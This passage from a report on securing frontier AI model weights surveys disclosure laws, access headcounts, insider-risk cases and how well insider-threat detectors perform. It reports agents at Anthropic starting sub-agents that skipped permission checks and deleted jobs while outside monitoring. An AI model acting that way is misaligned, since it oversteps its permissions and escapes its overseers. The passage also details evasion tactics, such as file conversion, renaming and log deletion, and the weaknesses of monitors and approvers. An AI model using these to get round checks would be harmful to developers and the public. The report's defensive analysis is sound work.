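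The SEC has shown some openness to simplifying its disclosure rules. Its chairman ordered a review of Regulation S-K in January 2026, and Wang's *SEC Soliciting Comments On Potential Deregulation Of Public Company Disclosures* (2026) reports that Commissioner Mark Uyeda suggested simplifying Item 106. Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* lists a proposal to "rationalize disclosure practices" for October. Hunton's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* named cybersecurity as a possible topic.

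The SEC's separate November proposal on executive pay, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), does not list Item 106 among the provisions to be amended. Both cybersecurity requirements were therefore still in force in early December 2026. They will probably remain so until at least the middle of 2027, because the SEC has to take public comments before it changes a rule.

### What the filings reveal

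Companies have disclosed few incidents. Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, found 54 filings under Item 1.05 from 36 companies up to 12 November 2025. Block treated each filing as a separate incident, but 15 of the companies filed more than once, and some of their later filings may be updates on an attack they had already reported. The number of incidents is therefore between 36 and 54.

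A rough comparison suggests how many incidents the materiality requirement excludes. Haapamäki and Sihvonen collected 3,440 Item 1C disclosures from 2024. If about that many companies are subject to the rule, 36 companies in 23 months is roughly 0.5% a year. In the Bitsight study, the rate of incidents among Marsh McLennan's insurance clients was 2.35% a year, although they were a different group of companies and an insurance notification requires no finding of materiality.

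The filings also overrepresent attacks that are hard to hide. An undated count by the data vendor edgar.tools covered 71 filings. Companies reported disruption to the business in 68% of them and confirmed that data had left the company in 38%. The vendor's method is unclear, so these percentages are only a rough guide. Copying model weights disrupts nothing, so the developer might have little to disclose beyond the theft itself.

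Investors react to the filings, at least those from small companies. Block found that share prices fell by an average of 3.07% between the day before a filing and five trading days after it. Companies worth less than $2 billion lost 7.49%, while larger ones gained 0.43%. These figures are not adjusted for wider market movements, but they give little reason to think that fear of a falling share price will push the largest companies to protect their weights.

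The yearly descriptions in Item 1C contain less information. Haapamäki and Sihvonen measured the length, repetitiveness and specificity of each one. Larger companies wrote differently from smaller ones, and companies also followed their peers. But past cyber incidents and material weaknesses in IT controls had no detectable influence on the text.

Investors and analysts barely responded to these texts. One possible explanation, according to Haapamäki and Sihvonen, is that the market already has the important news from faster channels, such as Form 8-K. They also point out that vague text can be a sensible security decision, because attackers read filings too. Industry experts think the requirement mainly benefits the company itself, by making it write down who is responsible for what.

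Companies do revise other parts of their reports after an attack. Edgar.tools was able to compare filings from before and after an incident for 40 companies. All 40 had made substantive changes to the risk factors section, and 88% mentioned the incident. This is compatible with the finding on Item 1C, because risk factors describe what could go wrong, while Item 1C describes who oversees it. However, *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?* (Adams and Moore, 2025) cites research on incidents from 2013 to 2016 in which companies disclosed more afterwards, with no evidence that the quality had changed.

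It is harder to tell whether the text predicts later breaches, and most of the evidence predates Item 1C. Some early studies found that voluntary disclosures about cybersecurity predicted breaches. Research reviewed by Adams and Moore found that longer disclosures were associated with more incidents, but that the link weakened after the SEC issued guidance on the subject in 2011. A plausible reason is that only worried companies raised the subject before the guidance. Afterward, lawyers at companies with ordinary risks added similar paragraphs, so a mention of hacking no longer distinguished one company from another.

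Regulators have done little to make companies' cybersecurity disclosures more specific. *Key Considerations for the 2025 Annual Reporting Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) notes that the SEC had sent a limited number of comment letters about Item 1C, several of them to companies that had left the item out entirely.

### Which AI developers have to file

The duty applies to companies whose shares are registered in the United States, regardless of what their models can do. Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA are listed there and must meet both requirements. Foreign companies with US-listed shares, such as Alibaba, have similar duties under other forms.

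A listed parent reports on the whole group, so Alphabet's annual description of its cybersecurity need not mention Gemini's weights. A company's size also affects whether a theft is material. RAND's figure for training Gemini Ultra, nearly $200 million, is less than 0.1% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of about $350 billion. The training cost alone would hardly matter to a shareholder, so Alphabet would also have to consider lost competitiveness, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, which the SEC lists as examples of material effects. The danger to the public from a stolen model counts towards materiality only to the extent that it affects the company and its investors.

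OpenAI and Anthropic built their first frontier models as private companies, outside these rules. According to press reports, both were preparing for stock-market listings by late 2025. A newly listed developer has to discuss material cyber risks in its prospectus, and gives its first Item 106 description in its first annual report. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee had asked for Item 106 to apply to registration statements, the documents a company files to sell shares to the public for the first time, but the SEC did not add it to the standard form for new listings.

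Listed cloud providers store the weights of private developers. The SEC declined to exempt incidents on another company's systems from disclosure, and said that a single incident might require disclosure by both the provider and the customer, by only one of them, or by neither. If a thief copied a private developer's weights from a listed provider's servers, the developer would not have to file, and the provider would have to file only if the theft was material to its own shareholders.

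### Reports to directors

Public filings describe how information reaches the board, but surveys are needed to find out how well that process works. *Boards Are Having the Wrong Conversations About Cybersecurity*, a 2023 Harvard Business Review article by Lucia Milică and Keri Pearlson, describes a survey of 600 directors. About 69% said they agreed with their security chief, but only 47% served on boards that interacted with the security chief regularly, and almost a third saw the security chief only at board presentations.

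The directors' agreement with their security chiefs is weak evidence that the reports were good, because a director who sees one presentation a quarter has few ways to notice what it leaves out. The survey also predates the SEC's rules. Its questions covered contact and agreement, so the answers don't show which metrics directors received or whether they found them useful.

Guidance on what boards should receive is more specific. The National Association of Corporate Directors, which trains American board members, publishes a *Director's Handbook on Cyber-Risk Oversight* with the Internet Security Alliance. The handbook recommends metrics that are concise, free of jargon and relevant to the business, with trends and comparisons with peers. It also recommends that managers estimate the company's financial exposure, so that directors can decide which risks to accept, reduce or insure.

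Two parts of this advice, peer comparison and financial estimates, are difficult to apply to model weights. A developer has few peers, and they publish little it could use for comparison. Insurance can pay for part of a loss but cannot retrieve a stolen file, so a financial estimate may make the risk look more manageable than it is. The advice on trends is easier to follow if the company keeps its definitions fixed.

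NIST's 2024 revision of its measurement guide, SP 800-55, sorts security metrics into four types by what they measure. The table applies these types to model weights at a hypothetical developer.

| Type | What it measures | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | How far the company has put a safeguard in place | 46 of the 50 servers that hold weights send logs to the monitoring team |
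| Effectiveness | Whether the safeguard achieves its purpose | The team detected seven of ten staged attempts to copy the weights |
| Efficiency | How quickly the safeguard works | The slowest of the seven responses took 31 hours |
| Impact | What the result means for the organisation's goals | A thief could have copied the whole file in 22 hours |

A board that received only the first row would see 92% coverage and probably be satisfied. With the second row, it could ask how three attempts escaped notice. If all three went through the four servers that send no logs, the missing 8% matters far more than its size suggests. The last two rows show that even a detected theft could have succeeded. A company that reports only implementation measures can therefore give its directors the wrong impression even if every figure is accurate.

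### Laws on weight security and theft

Some newer laws address AI models directly and apply to both private and listed developers. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them adequately and report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies that sign it a more detailed way to comply. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027.

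| Rule | When a company must report a theft of weights | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Item 1.05 | The theft is material to investors | Four business days after the company decides so | The public |
| EU Code of Practice | The theft is a serious cybersecurity breach | Five days after the company becomes aware | The EU's AI Office |
| California SB 53 | The theft results in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police in the 24-hour case |
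| New York RAISE Act | The theft meets a definition close to California's | 72 hours | An office in the state's financial regulator |

If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and used them quietly, California's SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft as such until somebody was hurt. New York's legislature originally passed a broader test, which required developers to report a theft if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that moved it towards California's wording but kept New York's shorter reporting deadline.

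In the invented theft used earlier to define detection times, an analyst recognised the theft at 10:00 on 21 March. The resulting reporting deadlines differ widely, and none would have begun if the analyst had overlooked the alert. A signatory of the EU Code would have until 26 March to send its first report, and would then have to update it at least every four weeks until it had resolved the incident. New York's 72-hour deadline would fall on the morning of 24 March if the theft met the state's definition. California would require nothing unless someone had been injured. A listed developer would have no fixed date until it decided that the theft was material.

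A 2022 federal law, CIRCIA, will also require companies in critical infrastructure sectors to report cyber incidents confidentially to CISA within 72 hours. CISA's rules for implementing the law were still pending when the banking associations wrote to the SEC in April 2026.

These laws also require developers to disclose some information about security before any theft occurs. Under SB 53, developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer. Companies largely decide how much detail to give, and the law prescribes no metric. Some developers also publish risk reports that go beyond these requirements.

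The EU Code comes closest to specifying the measurements a board would need. Signatories must state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. For unreleased weights, the Code's measures include a register of every device and location that stores them, limits on how fast data can leave through interfaces with access to them, and an audit of access permissions at least every six months. The Code also calls for signatories to limit how many people have less restricted access, but does not specify a number. Signatories describe their security measures to the AI Office, which can ask for details a company would want to keep from attackers.

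## AI companies' disclosures: who can reach the weights

Before a company can choose the access limit that the EU Code leaves open, it has to decide whom to count.

### Whom and what to count

The simplest count covers people with standing access, which is permission to read the weights at any time. It leaves out engineers who can get access for a few hours to do a job, or who can use an emergency account when the normal approval system is down. It also leaves out administrators who cannot read the weights but can grant themselves permission or change the software that checks permissions. Contractors may have the same permissions as employees, and a cloud provider's staff may be able to reach the machines that run the model.

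Programs can also access the weights. A server that answers users' questions has to load them, so it runs under a service account, an identity that belongs to a program and has its own permissions. Anyone who can change the server's code or copy the account's credentials can use those permissions. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, often works with the permissions of the employee who started it, and may start other agents.

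The table shows an invented developer. It counts each person once, in the first row that fits.

| Who or what has access | Number | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with standing permission to read the weights | 20 | 20 |
| Staff who can obtain temporary or emergency access | 45 | 65 |
| Administrators who can grant themselves access or change the systems that guard the weights | 35 | 100 |
| Contractors with any of these permissions | 15 | 115 |
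| Cloud and data-centre staff who can reach the machines | 85 | 200 |
| Service accounts | 60 | 260 |
| AI agents running with access on the day of the count | 40 | 300 |

This company could truthfully report 20, 200 or 300. If it replaced ten standing permissions with temporary ones, the narrowest count would fall from 20 to 10, but 200 people could still reach the weights.

Agents are the hardest to count because their number can change within minutes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's second risk report, describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start sub-agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's automated monitoring did not cover these agents, and a headcount would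 have included only the employee. The company learned of the agents only because of the deletion.

A count based on the payroll also misses outsiders with employee-level access. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave researchers from METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, the same access to internal systems as employees. If such access ever extends to systems that hold weights, the count should include these researchers.

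Some companies try to eliminate standing access. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to replace persistent, high-privilege access to weights with temporary access that carries the fewest permissions needed for the job (Anthropic, 2026). Under such a system, the number of people with standing access could fall to zero while hundreds could still request temporary access, so a board would also need to know how long people use that access.

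Suppose the invented developer withdraws its 20 standing permissions, and all 65 people in the first two rows request four-hour sessions instead. If each uses ten sessions a year, staff have 2,600 person-hours of access a year, down from 175,200 when 20 people had access around the clock. Someone who steals an employee's password has far fewer chances to use it. But an employee who plans a theft can wait for a session, and four hours is long enough to copy a terabyte at one gigabit per second.

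### From a headcount to a risk

A simple model estimates the risk of misuse from the number of people with access. Suppose each of n people has the same chance p of misusing their access in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.1%, the risk is about 18% a year for 200 people and 2% for 20. Over five years, it is 63% for 200 people and just under 10% for 20.

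The 0.1% value for p is only an illustration. At 0.01%, the yearly risk for 200 people would be 2%, so a tenfold error in p matters as much as a tenfold error in the headcount. The model is more useful for comparisons, because cutting the list from 200 people to 20 reduces the yearly risk nine- or tenfold at either value of p.

People also differ in what they can do and how likely they are to do it. A technician who can unplug a server but not read its memory adds less risk than a researcher who can copy the weights. Removing 180 such technicians from a company's access list might shorten the list by 90% but reduce the risk by much less. Behavioural alerts, another candidate indicator, are meant to identify the few people who are likely to misuse their access.

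The independence assumption fails when something affects many people at once, such as mass layoffs or a foreign recruiter who approaches a whole team. Suppose p is 0.01% in nine years out of ten and 0.91% in the tenth, which still averages 0.1%. For 200 people, the chance of at least one misuse is 2% in an ordinary year and 84% in the bad one, or about 10% on average. The simple model's 18% is higher than that average but far below the risk in the bad year. A board that tracked only headcount would get no warning of the bad year, because the number stays at 200.

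An outside attacker who takes over the company's login system may be able to use every account on the list. The accounts are then not independent at all, and it hardly matters whether there are 20 or 200.

### What a second approver changes

Two-party authorisation requires a second person to approve a sensitive action, such as opening the weights. A dishonest request succeeds only if the approver is complicit or fails to notice the dishonesty. If this happens with probability q, each person's yearly chance of a successful misuse falls from p to pq, and the company's risk becomes 1 − (1 − pq)^n. With 200 people, p = 0.1% and q = 10%, the risk is 2%, the same as for 20 people without a second approver. If approvers let half of dishonest requests through, the risk is 9.5%.

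If honest approvers catch every dishonest request, a thief needs an accomplice. In the simple model, the chance that at least two people are willing to misuse their access in the same year is about 1.7% among 200 people and 0.02% among 20. Cutting the list tenfold reduces that chance more than ninetyfold, so a short list is even more valuable when the company requires a second approval. The actual risk of collusion should be lower still, because the two would have to find each other and one would need the authority to approve the other's request.

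Shared causes weaken this protection. In the example with one bad year in ten, the average chance that at least two of 200 people are willing rises from 1.7% to 5.5%, even though the average p is unchanged. In the bad year, the chance is 54%.

Carelessness is probably the more common problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes how employees review commands before the company's coding agent runs them. This check appeared weak even against simple attempts to make a malicious command look relevant. Anthropic thinks this is probably because reviewers almost never find anything malicious and so become less careful. Managers who approve requests for weight access may become careless for the same reason, since nearly all the requests will be honest.

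A company can estimate q, the rate at which approvers accept requests they should refuse, by having its security team submit such requests. If approvers accept five out of 50, q is about 10%. A board would learn more from this estimate than from a statement that the company has a two-party rule.

The rule also has to apply to every route to the weights. An administrator who can change the approval software without a second person does not need an approver, which is why Anthropic's 2024 plans combined multi-party authorisation with mandatory code review. Emergency accounts may bypass approval by design, and a service account reads the weights without separate approval each time. A board should therefore see how many accounts are exempt and how often anyone has used the emergency accounts.

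### Fewer copies

RAND advised developers in 2024 to centralise all copies of their weights on a limited number of monitored systems with access controls, and to authorise fewer people to reach them. Keeping fewer copies can also reduce the number of people with access, because every copy has its own access list. For example, a company might have a main copy, a backup and a third copy for its testing team, with 20 people able to read each one. If five people are on all three lists and everyone else is on only one, 50 people can read the weights. Deleting the two extra copies reduces that to 20 without removing anyone from the main list.

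Many researchers need to run experiments on a model but do not need its files. Anthropic's 2024 plans include research tools that give no direct access to the weights. This moves part of the risk to the tools, since a flaw in a tool could expose the weights to all of its users.

Commercial success tends to increase the number of people who can reach the weights. A developer that sells its model through several cloud providers needs copies in many data centres, each with its own staff. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent, partly because it keeps adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies in maturity. A headcount limited to the developer's own staff would not include the growing number of people with access at these providers.

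### What developers publish

Anthropic's February report lists ten controls that protect its weights. The last column of the table suggests a figure a board could request for each control.

| Control | Purpose | Figure to request |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outbound bandwidth | Slow down large transfers and make them easier to notice | Hours needed to copy the full weights |
| Two-party approval | Prevent one person or one stolen account from opening the weights | Share of planted dishonest requests that approvers refuse |
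| Approved software only | Block malware on employees' devices | Number of exempt devices |
| Hardware security keys | Defeat fake login pages | Accounts that can log in without a key |
| Approved devices only | Keep other devices out of systems that hold weights | Number of approved devices |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Block copies to storage outside the company's control | Copies found in unapproved places |
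| Hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts | Limit the use of stolen credentials | Privileged accounts exempt from the rule |
| Separated networks | Keep an intruder away from more sensitive systems | Open routes from office systems to the weights |
| Central monitoring | Find suspicious patterns across systems | Share of weight-holding machines that send logs |
| Location rules for privileged actions | Make stolen credentials useless from elsewhere | Number of approved network locations |

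Outsiders can learn from the list which defences exist, but very little about how widely Anthropic applies them. The list gives the hourly interval for re-authentication, but not the bandwidth limit or the number of people who can request access. It does not even include implementation measures, as NIST's measurement guide defines them.

The August report lists the same ten controls, according to the commentary. It also contains caveats on six of them, but Anthropic redacted the caveats and did not identify the six controls. In February, two-party approval was the only listed control with a marked redaction. An outside reader cannot tell whether the additional caveats mean that the controls had become weaker or that Anthropic had described them more frankly.

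Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. It had not done so for the August report, according to the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic also has a procedure for showing redacted material to others. For its *Sabotage Risk Report* on an earlier model, it gave its technical employees access to the redacted text and planned to show it to some external reviewers, who would comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

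Other developers publish similar commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that every policy it reviewed commits the developer to protecting the weights of more dangerous models from increasingly sophisticated thieves. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that more than one person must approve access to storage holding sensitive research weights. Google DeepMind and Amazon also make such commitments in the frameworks that SaferAI scored.

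None of these disclosures gives the number of people who can reach the weights, and no frontier developer seems to have published one. It is reasonable to keep names and job titles secret, because they would help someone recruiting insiders choose targets. It is harder to see how an attacker would benefit from learning that fewer than 50 people at a company have access. A company that published a figure would also need to define who counts as having access.

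### The insiders outside Anthropic's standard

ASL-3, the stricter of Anthropic's two levels of protection, is meant to protect weights well against most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. It does not cover state attackers who specifically target the company, or "sophisticated insiders". In its February report, Anthropic applies this term to any insider who always has access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access.

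This definition does not depend on skill. In the invented company, it covers all 115 employees and contractors in the first four rows of the table. The headcount a board most needs is therefore roughly the number of people against whom Anthropic does not claim protection under the standard. Controls such as two-party approval still apply to them, but Anthropic does not promise that these controls are sufficient.

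Until May 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It called broadening the exclusion a minor revision, which is hard to assess without knowing how many employees can request access. The change may also affect protection against outsiders. The standard covers criminal groups, and a criminal who takes over such an employee's account gets the same permissions.

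Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, makes a recommendation for the whole industry. Once AI can automate or greatly speed up research in fields such as weapons or AI itself, developers should show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not gain significant help in causing a catastrophe. The restrictions would apply to everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this recommendation unilaterally. It plans to keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems.

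### Whether cloud staff are insiders

The definition of "sophisticated insiders" led to a public dispute over the companies that host Anthropic's models. Habryka (2025) argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic was probably breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in many of their data centres. Habryka reasoned that if a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, a competent team there could extract the weights because it would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines that hold them.

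Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments without exception. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. According to Habryka's summary of a later message, Clinton said that the May 2025 amendment on sophisticated insiders addressed the concern.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was outside the policy. He thought it natural to treat everyone with authorised access as an insider, whoever employs them, and pointed to CISA's definition of insider threats. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft. Habryka guessed that there was about a 6% chance that at least one of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

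Habryka and Karnofsky also disagreed about the size of the group. Habryka thought that Karnofsky's reading would make 2,000 to 3,000 people sophisticated insiders, and that readers of the policy would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and thought that Anthropic's own staff would outnumber the outsiders. Neither had a published count to settle the matter.

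Much of this difference came from the policy's reference to access to "systems that process model weights". A data-centre technician may have such access without permission to read the weights. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and did not know why the policy used the broader wording. He said he considered partner employees with only physical access to be within the standard, and his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them. He added that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know all the details.

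This clarification weakens the argument that the amendment settled the matter. If the standard covers technicians with physical access, Anthropic complies only if its partners' hardware can stop them. The February 2026 report, published about three months later, kept the disputed phrase and did not specify whether "insider" includes partner staff.

The remaining disagreement is technical. Another participant pointed out that Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee, whatever their privileges, can read customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps that undermined this claim. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. He also cited Anthropic's own paper on what data centres would need to do to resist physical attacks, and said most of those measures were not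 yet standard practice.

The Nitro review is good evidence about ordinary administrators at Amazon. It is weaker evidence about a team that can open the machine, and it does not cover Google's or Microsoft's servers. A developer could commission physical attacks on the hardware at each provider and count a site's staff among those who can reach the weights only if the attacks succeed. For the invented company, the results would determine whether to include the 85 cloud and data-centre workers in the total.

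## Court records and detection trials: insider-risk indicators

Insider-risk software looks for the few people on an access list who might misuse it, by comparing each person's behaviour with that of colleagues or with the person's own past. Companies commonly look for six signs:

- unusually large or numerous downloads;
- work at unusual hours;
- transfers to personal storage, such as a private cloud account or a portable drive;
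- resignation;
- outside work that the employee has not disclosed;
- reports from colleagues.

Court documents record insider-risk indicators in two cases at AI developers. Linwei Ding took chip and software designs from Google, and Xuechen Li allegedly took source code from xAI. Neither is known to have taken weights, but both had broad access to their employers' AI systems.

### Nineteen months at Google

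Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on software for the data centres that train its models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. He pasted the contents of internal documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

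The indictment cited more than 500 files. Prosecutors later put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The documents covered Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

Soon after the uploads began, a Chinese start-up offered Ding a post as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He spent almost five months in China, where he helped the start-up raise money, and by May 2023 he had founded his own company. He did not tell Google about either company. Google had an alert for when an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another. According to the indictment, quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*,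 a colleague scanned Ding's badge at his American office on 4, 6 and 8 December 2023 while Ding was in China. Prosecutors did not allege that the colleague knew about the uploads, and the indictment does not record whether the alert went off.

On 2 December, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and another of Google's checks detected the upload. He told an investigator on 8 December that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave, then signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Later that month, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the earlier files to his own computer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

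He resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It then locked his laptop and found the older uploads by searching his network history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets while working with Chinese* (2024). The first upload had taken place 19 months earlier.

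Google had the logs it needed to find the uploads, but nobody had searched them. It had kept them far longer than 90 days, the standard retention period that Mandiant criticises. If the investigator had searched them on 8 December, Google could have found the uploads before Ding copied the files to his own machine.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the trade-secret convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a sentence of one year minus a day in prison, two years of supervised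 release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In a case unrelated to AI, an engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files on missile-detection technology was sentenced to 46 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Because sentences vary this much, a developer cannot rely much on deterrence.

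### Seventeen days at xAI

Li was one of xAI's first 20 or so engineers and worked on its Grok models. xAI's complaint, filed on 28 August 2025, alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July. That day, he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares. He had accepted a job at OpenAI by the time he resigned on 28 July. On 1 August, his last day, he signed a certificate stating that he had returned all of xAI's documents.

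xAI found the transfer on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from its data-protection software. The copying was then 17 days old, and Li had been gone for ten. According to the complaint, he had renamed and compressed the files and deleted his browser history and system logs, and he admitted this in writing with his lawyer present.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts, and barred him from working on generative AI at any competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its files. He also faced a criminal investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The order was temporary and did not decide whether he had stolen anything.

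OpenAI withdrew its job offer. xAI sued OpenAI too, but the judge dismissed that case in February 2026 and again in June, the second time without permission to amend (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026). She found that xAI had not plausibly alleged misconduct by OpenAI itself. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that a company would also struggle to prove from outside that stolen code had shaped a rival's model. A developer that misses a theft when it happens may therefore find little evidence of it later.

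| Sign | Ding | Li (as alleged) |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual downloads | Hundreds of files over eleven months, converted from notes | Renamed and compressed files on 25 July |
| Unusual hours | None recorded | None recorded |
| Personal storage | Two personal accounts | Personal storage outside xAI's control |
| Resignation | Almost eight months after the main uploads | Three days after the copying |
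| Undisclosed outside work | A job offer from one start-up; founder of another | A job accepted at OpenAI |
| Reports from colleagues | None recorded | None recorded |
| What exposed the copying | News of a conference appearance | A routine log review |

Use of personal storage was the most useful indicator because it appeared in both cases at the moment of copying. Li's resignation would have been a good reason to check his recent activity, but a check of Ding's last 30 days would have missed his main uploads. Both companies also obtained a signed assurance, so telling the board that 100% of leavers had signed one would not have revealed the missing files.

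A theft of weights would involve far more data. Even at a megabyte per page, Ding's 14,000 pages would total 14 gigabytes, about 1.4% of a one-terabyte model. The employer also eventually found out in all of these cases, so they provide little evidence about thieves who avoid logged transfers.

### Detection trials

Real insider thefts are rare, and companies seldom share their logs, so researchers often test detection software on data from simulated companies. The best-known data come from the CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University, and *Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013) describes how they were made. A program generates logins, emails, web visits and file copies for simulated employees, some of whom follow a script for theft or sabotage. In one script, an employee who has never worked late or used a portable drive starts doing both, uploads data to WikiLeaks and soon leaves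 the company.

*Analyzing Data Granularity Levels for Insider Threat Detection Using Machine Learning* (Le, Zincir-Heywood and Heywood, 2020) reports that software detected up to 85% of the malicious insiders in these data while wrongly flagging 0.78% of everyone else.

Such results overstate what a company should expect. One widely used version of the dataset has 70 malicious insiders among 1,000 employees. About 89% of the flags from a detector with these scores would be correct at that rate, but only 3.5% would be correct at a company with one thief among 3,000 staff. The scripts also contain many of the signs that designers of detection software already look for, whereas Ding spread his copying over eleven months. Simulated staff probably behave more regularly than real ones, who change teams, rush to meet deadlines and work at night when a training run fails.

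Trials with real staff address this last problem. Maloof and Stephens (2007), of the American research organisation MITRE, tested a system called ELICIT on employees' actual use of a network, with staged misuse added. It detected 84% of the staged cases and wrongly flagged 1.5% of users per day, or about 23 of 1,548 people. At that rate, it would raise about 5,750 false flags over 250 working days, nearly four per employee, though many may fall on the same people.

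In *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, Senator, Goldberg and colleagues (2013) used records of about 5,500 people at a large company. An independent red team added the malicious activity. The researchers ranked "user-days", each covering one person's activity on one day. Malicious user-days were 65 times as common among the top 50 as in the data overall. Even at that concentration, if one user-day in 3,000 were malicious, the top 50 would contain only about one.

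Both field trials give a more realistic false-alarm rate than the synthetic data, but the thefts were still simulated, using people or records that followed a scenario. The trials cannot establish how often the software would catch an employee who had studied it and had months to prepare.

### One thief among 3,000

These weak results follow from the base rate, which is how common thieves are before anyone looks at a flag. Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the detector's two error rates to give its precision, the share of raised flags that are correct:

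precision = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ (detection rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a developer has 3,000 staff, one of whom is a thief. Its software flags 90% of thieves and 1% of honest people. On average, it flags 0.9 thieves and about 30 honest people, so its precision is 0.9 ÷ 30.9, or about 3%.

Raising the detection rate barely improves precision. Software that caught every thief would still flag the same 30 innocent people, so its precision would be only 3.2%. For half of the original software's flags to be correct, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.03%.

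In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson argued that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness when intrusions are rare. In his example, a network produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, it can raise a false alarm on no more than one ordinary record in 100,000 if two-thirds of its alarms are to be real. The same arithmetic applies to monitoring staff for insider threats.

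### Ways to get more from a flag

Combining signals can help a great deal if they are independent. Suppose the company acts only when two flags agree, each with the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate. The expected number of innocent people flagged falls from 30 to 0.3 and precision rises to 73%, but the company catches 81% of thieves instead of 90%.

Real signals overlap, however. An engineer with a deadline works late and also downloads more files. If a fifth of the innocent people who trigger the first flag also trigger the second, six innocent people are still flagged and precision is 12%. The best second signal has a different innocent explanation from the first, such as an undeclared directorship alongside an upload to personal storage. Google would have had that combination in Ding's case if it had known about his company.

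A developer can also limit monitoring to people with access to the weights. With 200 such people, one of them a thief, the original flag marks about two innocent people and has a precision of 31%. This improvement depends on assuming that the thief is in the group, which is reasonable for someone who copies the weights with their own permissions but not for someone who borrows a colleague's account. If the thief were equally likely to be any of the 3,000 staff, precision among the 200 would still be about 3%, although the developer would have far fewer flags to check.

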